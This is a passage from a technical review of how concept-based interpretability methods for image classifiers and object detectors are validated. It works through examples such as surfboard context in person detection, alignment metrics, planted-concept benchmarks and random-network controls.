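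The experiment confirms that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a concept vector represents its concept, but it doesn't prove that surroundings account for most of the accuracy. The second probes beat guessing by 24 percentage points and ordinary probes by 31, but this doesn't mean that 77% of a probe's success is spurious, because the 50 images were not a random sample of horse-free scenes. The first probe selected them because they resembled what it had learned to detect as a horse. Even a probe that relied only on the horse itself would make some mistakes, perhaps on cows and donkeys, and a second probe trained on those images would recognise horses by their legs and hide. The paper's examples include both kinds of mistake. The false positives for "car" showed surroundings such as roads and buildings, while those for "dog" suggested that features dogs share with other living animals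 mattered. Subtracting the second vector from the "dog" vector would therefore also remove information about dogs themselves.

The cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the procedure is printed, both probes train on the same 50 horse-free images. For the difference of means, sharing one of two equally large groups gives an expected similarity of about 0.5 even if every image is random, and a classifier trained on so few images should behave roughly the same way. A better baseline than sinks and toilets would be two probes for unrelated concepts that share their comparison images.

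Ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55% on new backgrounds, which is better evidence that probes depend on surroundings. Part of that drop may have occurred because the edited images look unnatural, but mask-trained probes lost only four points on the same edits.

### Surfboards, skis and stop signs

Motzkus and colleagues looked for spurious correlations in a detector rather than in concept vectors. They suspected that a detector trained on COCO's crowded photographs had learned to use one class of object to detect another. They computed mask-trained Net2Vec vectors for several concepts in a middle layer of SSD and produced glCA maps for single "person" detections. In each of the published examples, which cover "surfboard", "skis" and "stop sign", the filtered map concentrates on the named object. They conclude that the detector uses features "semantically not necessary" for recognising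 a person and that it needs further debugging before deployment.

The conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The vector represents surfboards.
2. Attribution on the surfboard shows that the detector used it to detect the person.
3. The detector should not need the surfboard.

The examples support the claim about the vector fairly well, because the bright pixels lie on the board and not on the water, where a pure sea detector would respond. But nearly every surfboard in COCO has a person on or near it, so the vector might represent a flat object under someone's feet. Motzkus and colleagues warn that training on masks determines where a vector responds but doesn't guarantee what it means. A tester could check this by applying the vector to photos of surfboards in a shop.

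The maps are much weaker evidence that the detector used the board. A filter that is good at locating surfboards will produce a map of surfboards even if they contributed very little to the detection. Suppose ordinary relevance propagation assigns 95% of the relevance to the person and 5% to the board, and the filter keeps 2% of the person's relevance and 80% of the board's. This leaves 1.9% of the original relevance on the person and 4% on the board, so the board accounts for 68% of the map.

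A control concept would help judge this. If a vector for "cloud" highlighted the clouds in the same photograph just as clearly, the surfboard map would mainly show that the vector can find surfboards. Motzkus and colleagues show no such control. They also do not say how many people beside surfboards produced maps like the published ones, and they did not remove the board to see whether the person's score fell.

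Dreyer and colleagues switched off channels in YOLOv6 and found that surfboard detections depended more on person channels than person detections did on surfboard channels. In some images, switching off only three person channels made the detector miss the surfboard. These results make it plausible that SSD relies on surfboards to some extent when it detects persons. The surfboard maps are therefore a good reason to investigate SSD further, but they don't establish how much or how often it relies on surfboards.

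No map can show whether the detector should work without the surfboard, because that depends on what the detector is for.

### Measuring how much attribution lies outside the box

A tester needs to know which features come from an object's surroundings before judging whether the detector should use them. Dreyer and colleagues' context score measures this as the share of a channel's positive attribution that lies outside the object's box. If a channel has a positive attribution of 0.4 for a detected frisbee and 0.3 of it lies outside the frisbee's box, the score for that detection is 0.75. For each class, the researchers average the score over the detections for which the channel was most relevant.

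The same channel can have very different scores for different classes. One channel in YOLOv6 responded to a wavy texture in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. This texture is part of the object for beds and birds but part of the surroundings for boats, so a single score per channel would be misleading.

To check the scores, the researchers altered the background of 60 detections in eight ways, using noise, grey and random colours at full and half strength, and recorded how much each channel's relevance changed. Across the four networks, the attribution-based context scores correlated with this measured sensitivity at 0.69. Scores computed from activations correlated at 0.65 but were far too high. In YOLOv6 they differed from the measured sensitivity by 41 percentage points (root mean square), compared with 17 for the attribution-based scores. Activations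 can inflate the score because a channel for giraffe skin, for example, is active on every giraffe in the picture, so the other giraffes count as context for the one being examined.

The check is reassuring about where the relevant features are, but it only compares one measurement of relevance with another. It doesn't show that a channel with a high context score has a large effect on the detection score, so the researchers also switched channels off.

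Dreyer and colleagues treat each channel as a concept but say that their method extends to directions. A tester could therefore calculate the share of a glCA map that lies outside the box. The box is a poor boundary for surfboards because a surfer's box usually includes part of the board. If 60% of the board's attribution falls inside the person's box, the context score is only 0.4, even though none of the board belongs to the person. Using COCO's object outlines instead would avoid this problem.

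### When is context a fault?

Lin and colleagues built COCO so that detectors could learn from context, whereas Motzkus and colleagues consider it a defect when a detector uses a surfboard to detect a person, because a person without a surfboard is still a person. But whether the object needs the feature is a poor criterion, since a car without wheels is still a car, and few people would object to a detector that recognises cars by their wheels. It is more useful to ask whether the correlation between feature and object will hold where the detector will be used, and what happens if it doesn't.

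A calculation shows how much the presence of one object should affect the detection of another that often appears with it. In the training data that Dreyer and colleagues examined, 97% of the images with a surfboard contain a person, and 5% of the images with a person contain a surfboard. The calculation assumes that half of all images contain a person, and that the detector's scores are probabilities, computed by Bayes' rule from an object's own appearance and these figures as if the two were independent evidence.

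- A vague shape that would get a "person" score of 0.50 on appearance alone gets 0.97 if there is a surfboard in the image.
- A clearly visible person with a score of 0.90 gets 0.895 if there is no surfboard.
- A clearly visible surfboard with a score of 0.90 gets 0.35 if there is no person.

For persons, the main risk is therefore a false detection, such as mistaking a wetsuit on a hanger in a surf shop for a person. The model is unlikely to miss a pedestrian who has no surfboard, because most people in the training data don't have one either. For surfboards, the main risk is a missed detection, and a board leaning against a wall may go undetected. The imbalance in this calculation agrees with what Dreyer and colleagues found when they switched channels off.

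Real detectors don't necessarily follow Bayes' rule, and they may respond to a whole scene rather than to one object. Zlotnikov and colleagues found many more missed objects when they moved COCO objects to new backgrounds, so we can't assume that context is harmless for detecting persons. But the calculation shows that the direction of the correlation matters. A tester who finds that surfboards raise "person" scores should look for false "person" detections beside surfboards before checking whether the detector misses people without surfboards.

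Even when a correlation is stable, whether it is a fault for a model to rely on it can depend on the model's purpose. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans, and it was right for 60.0% of people, compared with 50% for guessing. The network relied mainly on sex, which had a correlation of about 0.23 with binge drinking in the data. When the researchers retrained it on data without this correlation, accuracy fell to 53.3%. Relying on sex might be acceptable to someone who only wanted the best guess, but it was a fault for the researchers because they were looking for a sign of drinking in the brain.

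### Matched images and masks

The most direct way to fix a misaligned vector is to choose better comparison images. If 90% of the comparison images also show the sea, the term 0.8m disappears from the difference of means, and the accuracy of a detector that responds only to the sea falls from 90% to 50%.

The tester has to match every important companion, and some are hard to match. Photographs of people on a beach without surfboards are easy to find, so the tester can add people and sea to the comparison group. But only about 30 in 1,000 surfboard images have no people in them, so a set of surfboards without people is hard to collect. Matching also doesn't control for companions that nobody thought of.

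Horse-free images that an ordinary probe classifies as horse images can help show which common companions of horses the probe uses. The tester can add these false positives to the comparison group and train the probe again. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mention this as an alternative to subtracting one vector from another. Retraining seems safer because the new probe can keep any feature that still separates horses from the added images.

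A mask provides matched comparisons within each image, since the water around a surfboard counts as "not surfboard". This is probably why mask-trained vectors worked better on new backgrounds. A mask doesn't completely remove the influence of the surroundings, because each activation in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the image, so the activations on a surfboard contain some information about the water beside it. The vectors of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues still had only 23% of their positive contributions on the object, compared with 16% for ordinary classifiers.

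### Pulling entangled vectors apart

Another approach is to correct the vectors after training. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, beards and neckties often occur together because both are common in pictures of men, and their vectors point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, trained the vectors for all concepts together and added a penalty for similarity:

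loss = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

L_CAV is the usual loss for the difference of means, C is a matrix with one concept vector per row, and I is the identity matrix. Each off-diagonal entry of CCᵀ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, so the penalty is smallest when all the vectors are at right angles. The weight α sets how much the penalty counts.

The researchers checked what the vectors had captured by using a generative model that turns altered activations back into images. Moving the activations along the original "necktie" vector added a necktie to an image of a face, but also a moustache and glasses. The corrected vector added the necktie and changed the rest of the image much less.

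In a second experiment, where the correct answer was known, the researchers printed a timestamp on 40% of the images of blond-haired people and 0.5% of the others, and trained a network to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The heatmap for the original "timestamp" vector highlighted both the timestamp and the box, while the heatmap for the corrected vector concentrated on the timestamp. When the researchers subtracted the original vector from the activations to stop the network using timestamps, accuracy on clean images fell considerably. When they subtracted the corrected vector instead, the network performed well on both clean and timestamped images.

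These heatmaps are computed from the match between an image's activations and the concept vector, not from a class score. They therefore show what the vector responds to, regardless of how the network uses it. A tester who suspects that a "surfboard" vector responds to the sea could check this with the same kind of map before testing any detection.

The penalty pushes concept vectors towards right angles, but some pairs probably should not be perpendicular, such as beards and moustaches, which are both facial hair. If their true directions are 60 degrees apart, forcing a right angle turns each of them by about 15 degrees. With a large α, the vectors became perpendicular but much worse at recognising their concepts. Moderate values avoided this on average, although some concepts still lost accuracy, "young" most of all.

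Vectors at right angles to each other aren't necessarily correct, either. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that most directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the penalty is probably useful only with many concepts at once. The penalty also can't separate "surfboard" from "sea" unless someone has labelled the sea.

### Conditioning on other concepts

Instead of changing the vectors, a tester can ask what a concept adds once others are known, as Teneggi and Sulam's conditional tests do. ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, applies this idea to the activations of a layer. It works in two steps:

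1. Find the combinations of concepts and the combinations of activations that vary together most strongly. The true class counts as one of the concepts.
2. For each combination, add the concepts one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight, and credit each with the variance that it explains beyond those already added.

Suppose "sea" and "surfboard" have a correlation of 0.8 and a layer's activations depend only on "sea". Tested alone, "surfboard" explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance. In ICON, "sea" comes first and explains all the variance, leaving none for "surfboard" to explain.

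In the skin-lesion experiment, ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers of the network trained without it, however strong the correlation in the test data. The researchers also trained networks with the lens in up to 90% of the melanoma images, and the importance ICON assigned to the lens at the network's output rose to 43%. Early layers encoded the lens in both kinds of network, but this information reached the output only in the networks trained with the lens. By changing the test data and the network separately, the researchers showed that ICON can distinguish a correlation in the data from a shortcut in the model, at least for a feature as distinct as a lens.

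The rule for dividing shared variance can hide a real dependence, especially on a concept that closely follows the true class. This matters to a tester who wants to show that a model doesn't rely on a given concept. If activations depend equally on "sea" and "surfboard", which have a correlation of 0.8, whichever comes first gets 90% of the variance and the other gets 10%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine how to divide the shared part, and they chose this rule to reduce false positives.

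The researchers checked ICON against other tests in a network that predicts a person's age from a brain scan. They took the five concepts besides age that ICON ranked highest and the five that a linear probe ranked highest, which gave eight concepts because two were on both lists. Using a conditional independence test, they found that the prediction depended on three of the eight once age and the other seven were known. These were ICON's top three. The probe's top two, employment status and sex, were not significant. However, ICON attributed only 0.4% of the variance in the prediction to one of the three, the date of the scan, and about 0.1% to each of the others, compared with 77% to age. With data from 3,738 people, a test can detect effects too small to matter in practice.

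Like the conditional tests, ICON covers only the concepts on the tester's list, but it reports how much of the variance those concepts leave unexplained, which was about 22% for predicted age. The unexplained variance may come from missing concepts or from concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish between the two.

### Changing or choosing the images

Editing the photograph measures the effect on the actual score without depending on what the vector has captured. It is the best remedy for a single suspicious detection, provided that the tester also edits a patch of background as a control. Painting out a board from under a surfer is difficult, because the edit can damage the feet or leave the person standing on nothing.

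Besides removing the surfboard, the tester should paste surfboards into images without people, beside coats, statues and other upright shapes, and count the "person" detections. The calculation with COCO's figures suggests that false detections are the greater danger for "person", and they are easiest to count in these images because every "person" detection there is false.

When editing is impractical, the tester can look for unedited images that break the correlation. For the age predictions, Rane and colleagues selected people for whom the usual relation between a concept and age did not hold, and compared the errors for these people with those for a matched group. They found enough people for six of the eight concepts, and the error did not differ significantly for any of the six. For a detector, suitable images would include surfboards in shops and people on beaches without surfboards.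 The comparison groups need objects of similar size and visibility, or the detector may do worse on one group for reasons unrelated to the surfboard.

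## How concept tests are validated

People run a concept test because they don't know whether the model relies on the concept, so they usually have no known answer to compare the result with. Researchers instead check something related that they can observe, such as whether a map's bright pixels lie on the concept, or they construct cases in which they know the answer. Checks that need only labelled images are the easiest to run but establish the least.

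### Does the map highlight the concept?

Motzkus and colleagues used Broden's masks to measure how much of a glCA map falls on the concept. Their localisation score is

μ = (positive attribution inside the concept's mask) / (all positive attribution).

If the positive attributions in a map for "wheel" add up to 10, and those on wheels add up to 6, the score is 0.6. The researchers designed the score for maps of the whole image, not for single detections.

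Whether 0.6 is a good score depends on the concept's size. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over the image would score 0.05 for wheels that fill 5% of the image, but 0.5 for a sky that fills half. The ordinary LRP map of the same image is a stricter baseline. If that map covers a car evenly and the wheels make up a fifth of the car, the map scores 0.2 for wheels, so the concept vector accounts only for the improvement from 0.2 to 0.6.

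For most concepts, Net2Vec vectors in their best layer scored higher than those from any other method. The researchers note that this is unsurprising because Net2Vec trains its vectors to match masks. Pattern-CAVs scored lower in most layers, although they did best for "plant". The layers that gave the best maps were roughly the same for all the methods. For Net2Vec, the layers that matched masks best on new images also tended to have the best localisation, but a CAV's classification accuracy did not track its localisation. A tester who has masks should therefore not choose a CAV's layer by accuracy alone.

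A high localisation score can come from the filter rather than the detector. In the earlier example, the detector hardly used the surfboard, which received 5% of the relevance for a "person" detection. But 68% of the filtered map lay on the board, so the localisation score would be 0.68.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which examines how to check descriptions of a unit (a neuron, channel or concept vector), describes another weakness that applies to scores of this kind. In one example, a unit responds only to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A common measure is the share of images activating the unit that fit the description. "Pet" gets a perfect score of 1, but so does "animal", because every pet is an animal. The localisation score has the same form, with attribution in place of activating images, so replacing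 the wheel masks with masks of whole vehicles could not lower the score.

Intersection over union, the overlap measure that detectors use for boxes, gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal", which is too broad, a score of 0.5. Descriptions that are too narrow also score lower, with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.33 for "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks. One deletes half of the correct concept labels at random, and the other adds labels to images without the concept. A reliable measure's score should fall clearly in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve.

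Other measures fail most clearly when a concept is rare. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 images, out of 10,000, that show a concept. If a tester deletes 50 of the labels, the unit's accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.5%, and the difference in average activation between labelled and unlabelled images falls from 1 to 0.995. The F1 score falls from 1 to 0.67, and intersection over union from 1 to 0.5. The problem is milder for most concept probes, which have equal numbers of images with and without the concept, because deleting half the labels would then lower accuracy to 75%.

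Oikarinen and colleagues consider these checks necessary but not sufficient. Their preferred measures suit concept vectors better than attribution maps. A vector for "wheel" should respond to all of a wheel, but a detector may recognise a car from the rim of one wheel. A correct attribution map would then cover only a small part of the mask. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separately evaluates whether a method recognises that a concept is present and whether it locates the concept correctly. Its results cast doubt on how well current methods link explanations to the right part of an image.

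### Does the score fall when the highlighted pixels disappear?

Agreement with masks doesn't involve the detector's score, so Motzkus and colleagues added a two-step removal test:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution in the glCA map, remove them from the highest down, and record the class score of one detection along the way.
2. During the same removal, record how much of the relevance at the chosen layer still lies along the concept vector, and how the localisation score changes.

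In the first step, the class score fell much faster than when Motzkus and colleagues removed pixels at random. Pattern-CAV maps did particularly well, although they had localised most concepts poorly. The researchers suggest that these vectors encode more of the context, so their maps rank pixels highly if they matter to the detection in general. With Net2Vec, the score fell about as fast at first but then stayed higher. The researchers think this is because Net2Vec maps often give negative attribution to parts of the object other than the concept, so the test removes uninformative background before it removes those parts.

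The removal test can favour a worse concept map because it measures only how faithful a map is to the model, not how well it matches the concept. Suppose a detector recognises a car 20% from its wheels and 80% from its body. A perfect wheel map ranks the wheels first and leaves the other pixels unordered. A map that ignores the concept and ranks the whole car by relevance could make the score fall faster.

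Random removal is also a weak baseline. In most photographs, many random pixels fall on the background, so almost any map that highlights the car should do better. A comparison with maps for unrelated concepts, such as "eye" or "plant", would show whether the wheel vector contributes anything.

In the second step, the relevance along the concept vector and the localisation score both fell sharply after the first removals. Motzkus and colleagues take this as evidence that the map faithfully reflects how the model encodes the concept and how it uses it. The argument is partly circular, because the map determines which pixels are removed. Removing the brightest pixels in a map for a meaningless vector would probably reduce the relevance along that vector too. The result is a useful check that the backward pass finds the pixels that feed the chosen direction, but it doesn't show that the direction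 represents wheels.

A tester can avoid the circularity by choosing the pixels without the map. They could, for example, remove wheels that people have marked in 200 photographs of cars and record how far each car's score falls. If glCA measures reliance on wheels, the scores should fall most for the cars that had the most relevance along the "wheel" vector before the removal. As a control, the tester could remove equally large patches of bodywork.

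The control matters because removal creates images unlike any in the training data, and a detector may react to a grey patch as well as to the missing wheel. *VisionLogic* (2025), which checks concepts by blurring small regions, lists the same limitation, since the blur itself may cause part of a change in activation.

### Does the vector still recognise the concept elsewhere?

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues proposed three kinds of metric for concept alignment. All three concern the vector and the images, so none requires the model's output.

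*Hard accuracy* is a probe's accuracy after the researchers replace the backgrounds of the test images with random images that do not contain the concept. A probe that recognises horses by the pasture behind them should have low hard accuracy.

The *segmentation score* is the share of the vector's positive contributions that falls inside the concept's mask. Each grid position contributes the weighted sum of its activations, plus an equal share of the classifier's constant. The formula resembles glCA's localisation score, but the segmentation score measures where the vector's evidence for the concept lies, regardless of how the detector uses that evidence.

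*Augmentation robustness* measures how little the vector responds to a change that leaves the concept in place:

R = 1 − mean(|v · Δa| / |Δa|).

Δa is the change in activations, and v has length 1. R is 1 if Δa is at right angles to v and 0 if Δa lies entirely along v. The researchers flipped the images, removed their colour, added noise and replaced their backgrounds.

The table gives the averages for vectors trained on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. "Pooled" vectors have one weight per channel, while the others have a separate weight for every position. The mixed vector is the average of the classifier's vector and the mask-trained one, and the joint vector is trained on both objectives at once.

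| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Mask-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Joint | 81.5% | 54.4% | 0.147 | 0.961 |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
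| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Mask-trained, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |
| Joint, pooled | 82.1% | 54.7% | 0.152 | 0.956 |

The mask-trained vectors are the least accurate on ordinary photographs but the best on every alignment metric. Mixing them with the classifier's vectors improves alignment without reducing accuracy. The difference of means is the least aligned throughout, which fits the glCA results, where it also captured the surroundings. Even the best hard accuracy is only about 11 points above guessing.

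The segmentation scores favour the mask-trained vectors for the same reason the localisation scores favour Net2Vec. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that a robustness metric loses diagnostic value if the probe was trained with the same alteration, and the same reasoning applies to masks. Hard accuracy is a fairer comparison because no probe was trained on replaced backgrounds.

A random direction would have a robustness of about 0.997, higher than any unpooled vector achieved for any of the four changes. The layer has about 100,000 activations, and in a space of that size a random direction has an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.0025 with any given change. It is robust because it responds to almost nothing, including the concept. Robustness values, even high ones, are therefore informative only for comparing vectors that already recognise the concept about equally well.

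When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested "dog" vectors, a step along the vector raised the scores of dog breeds in about 70% of images, compared with around 50% for most other classes. However, all types of vector gave similar results, including those that did poorly on hard accuracy. Passing this check shows that a vector contains some information about dogs, but not that it excludes information about their surroundings, such as pastures and sofas.

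### Can the test find a concept that researchers planted?

The most informative checks use a network whose response to a concept is known. Pfau and colleagues built two such benchmarks to compare RCAV, which takes a finite step along the concept vector, with TCAV, which uses the gradient.

The first benchmark uses Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. The researchers replaced the clothes' surfaces with textures and trained a network on images where every T-shirt had a spiral pattern and other classes had other patterns. They then blended textures in new images, for example making a spiral T-shirt 10% more like a zigzag one, and recorded how much the network's output changed.

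The second uses CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph-node slides. The researchers raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue and left the healthy tissue unchanged, so that the network could learn to use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of individual images by 3%, which is almost invisible to a person, and again recorded the change in output.

This change is the known answer for each image. Pfau and colleagues measured how often each method correctly predicted which of two images had the larger change. They also labeled the quarter of images with the largest changes as sensitive, and measured how often each method ranked a sensitive image above one of the others. Random guessing would score 50% on both measures.

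| Benchmark | Measure | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | Pairs in the right order | 64% | 53% |
| Textures | Sensitive image ranked higher | 77% | 51% |
| Contrast | Pairs in the right order | 92% | 45% |
| Contrast | Sensitive image ranked higher | 94% | 55% |

The contrast comparison comes from the layer where TCAV did worst. In the other three layers that Pfau and colleagues report, TCAV ordered 68% to 70% of pairs correctly and RCAV 83% to 91%, so RCAV was still clearly better, but TCAV was not useless. For textures, RCAV worked best in two neighbouring layers and found nothing in the others. A tester who didn't already know the answers could easily have picked a layer where RCAV fails.

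The researchers attribute RCAV's advantage to its finite step, because the gradient can miss nonlinear effects. Their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. A step of 0.1 should behave almost like a gradient, yet it ordered 81% of the contrast pairs correctly, compared with 94% for a step of 10 (the paper also gives 92% for what appears to be the same setting). The average change in output was also proportional to the step length between 0.1 and 10, as it would be for a linear response.

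Most of the gap more likely arises because RCAV measures the change in a probability, as the benchmark apparently does, while TCAV as Kim and colleagues defined it uses the score before conversion to a probability. If that score rises by 1 relative to the alternative, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 becomes only 0.996. The two methods can therefore rank the same images very differently. To use TCAV on single images, one could first try taking the gradient of the probability.

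Neither benchmark includes a concept that the network is known to ignore, so they measure how well a method ranks images but do not measure how often a test wrongly rejects its null hypothesis. RCAV's negative controls address false positives, but the researchers did not know the true answers for those controls. The planted cue was also very strong, since it marked every cancerous image in the training set. Rane and colleagues' experiment with an artificial microscope lens is a better model in both respects, because they trained some networks on images without the lens and others on sets where it appeared in different shares of the melanoma images.

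Researchers can know how images were generated without knowing how the network classifies them. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses synthetic images in which rules about 16 concepts determine the class, but its evaluation does not separate the concepts from possible shortcuts in the background. A network could classify these images correctly without following the rules, and an explanation that recovered the rules would then be wrong about the network. The paper's benchmark of bee photographs has a related problem, because every image of a class has the same concept labels whether or not the concepts are visible. Pfau and colleagues avoided this by altering each image and measuring the network's response.

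### What does the test find in an untrained network?

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds learned concepts in it must be mistaken. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this idea into a statistical test. The test compares the method's result on the trained network with its results on many copies with random weights, then calculates a p-value as in a permutation test, with the random copies in place of shuffled data.

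They demonstrated the test on language networks, using 100 random copies in each experiment:

- **Film reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a review was positive far better than guessing. No layer was significantly better than the random copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes again beat simple guessing in BERT, but only the middle layers were significantly better than random copies.
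- **Place names.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model called Pythia. The model's input representation of the words already explained about 45% of the variation. After passing through random layers, it still explained about 38%. The later trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, but the improvement was small compared with what the input already contained.

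A comparison with guessing attributes to the network information that was already in the input. This probably happens in vision too, because random filters still pass on much of an image's colour and brightness. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an example using CRAFT, a method that extracts concepts automatically. In a ResNet50 with random weights, the three most relevant concepts for "chain saw" were mainly based on colour.

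The thesis counts this as a pass, because the concepts differed drastically from those in a trained network. By the standard of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, it could count as a failure, because the method still returned an explanation when there was nothing to explain. The first standard shows that the method responds to the network's weights, and the second shows how much of its output a tester should discount. However, the demonstration covers only one class and relies on a visual comparison.

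One objection to untrained controls is the lower CAV accuracy that Pfau and colleagues noted. Another is that they can hide a real dependence. A trained layer that encodes "red" no better than a random one may still contain the colour, and later layers may use it. The position paper makes this point about parts of speech.

An untrained network is the right control for testing whether a detector has *learned* to use surfboards to detect people, but not for testing whether its output depends on them. An untrained detector's "person" score is an arbitrary function of the image, so painting out a surfboard will change it slightly. A test that rejects the hypothesis "this concept makes no difference" is therefore correct, even though the detector has learned nothing.

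Randomising only part of the network can make the control more relevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives, including giving new random weights to a single block of layers. For a concept test, a tester could keep the early part of the detector, which encodes the surfboard, and randomise the late part, which turns activations into scores. The concept vector would be as accurate as before, which answers Pfau and colleagues' objection, but the detector would lose its learned use of the surfboard. If the glCA map for "person" still highlighted the surfboard as clearly, the highlighting would come from the vector rather than from the detector's decision. Motzkus and colleagues do not report such a check.

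Another option is to randomise the explanation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applying sparse autoencoders, the type of network that *BlueGlass* uses, to a language model's activations. In some versions they fixed the units' directions or activation patterns at random values, and in another they kept the directions close to random starting points. These versions scored about as well as fully trained ones on how interpretable the units were (0.87 against 0.90), how well individual units identified concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and how precisely they could edit the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

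The comparison is a slightly weaker criticism than it seems, because directions that stay "close" to their starting points could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves some room for learning. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran an experiment with known answers. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, and three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. A high score on a standard metric is therefore weak evidence until someone has measured what a random version scores, and the same applies to augmentation robustness.

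### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that random controls are only a first step, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with stated assumptions and a margin of error. This requires them to specify which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure its errors.

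For a concept test, the question might be how much the detection score for a person would change if the surfboard were absent. Each allowed explanation might be a single direction in one layer, and its error would be the difference between the predicted and actual change. If even the best direction predicts the changes badly, the single-direction assumption is wrong. Pfau and colleagues found signs that it is wrong for textures.

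Sometimes several explanations fit equally well. The paper gives the example of a network with two internal units that both copy the input, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit is sufficient on its own, so an analysis that looks for a smallest sufficient part could return either one, and the result would give no reason to prefer it.

The same redundancy can mislead a tester who removes a concept from an image. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 whenever it finds a face or a surfboard. If an image contains both, painting out only one leaves the score at 0.9, so a tester who tries each edit separately will conclude that neither object matters. Painting out both would reveal the dependence. If painting out the surfboard has no effect, that is good evidence that the surfboard is unnecessary for this detection, but weaker evidence that the detector never uses surfboards.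 The paper's general remedy is to ask a wider range of questions about the network, although with many concepts nobody can test every combination.

The proposal exempts exploratory work that only aims to generate hypotheses. This covers using glCA as a debugging tool, but concluding that a detector uses surfboards to recognise people requires a control and a measure of uncertainty.

### What a full validation reports

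A tester might want to know, for example, whether a method can reveal a detector's reliance on accompanying objects. A full validation would report at least the false positive rate, power, alignment and intervention effect.

To measure the **false positive rate**, the tester trains detectors on images with small artificial objects pasted in at random, regardless of class. The tester edits the images to check that these objects do not affect the detectors' scores, then runs the complete concept test, including the choice of layer and any correction for multiple tests. If 10 of 200 independent cases give a significant result, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 9.0%. Testing one detector in 200 ways would give a less reliable estimate, because the results would share that detector's peculiarities.

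To measure **power**, the tester pastes the objects next to people in different shares of the training images, so that the detectors learn to rely on them to different degrees. The result should be a curve showing how often the method finds objects at each effect size. If the method finds 90% of the objects that change a person's score by 0.10 but only 15% of those that change it by 0.02, a negative result makes a large effect unlikely but is only weak evidence against a small one.

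For **alignment**, the tester reports hard accuracy and a localisation or segmentation score for the actual concept, using images that were not used to compute the vector. Each figure needs a baseline, such as the concept's share of the image area or the score of an unrelated vector. This test can't rely on the artificial objects, because a pasted sticker has no objects or scenery that it naturally appears with. A method that handles stickers perfectly may still confuse surfboards with the sea.

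The **intervention effect** is the change in the detector's score when the tester removes the concept from real images, minus the change after a control edit of the same size. If removing surfboards lowers "person" scores by 0.06 on average and removing equal patches of background lowers them by 0.01, the effect is a drop of 0.05. The tester should report the effect's confidence interval and how much the effect varies between images, because an average drop of 0.05 could mean a small drop for everyone or a missed detection for one person in twenty.
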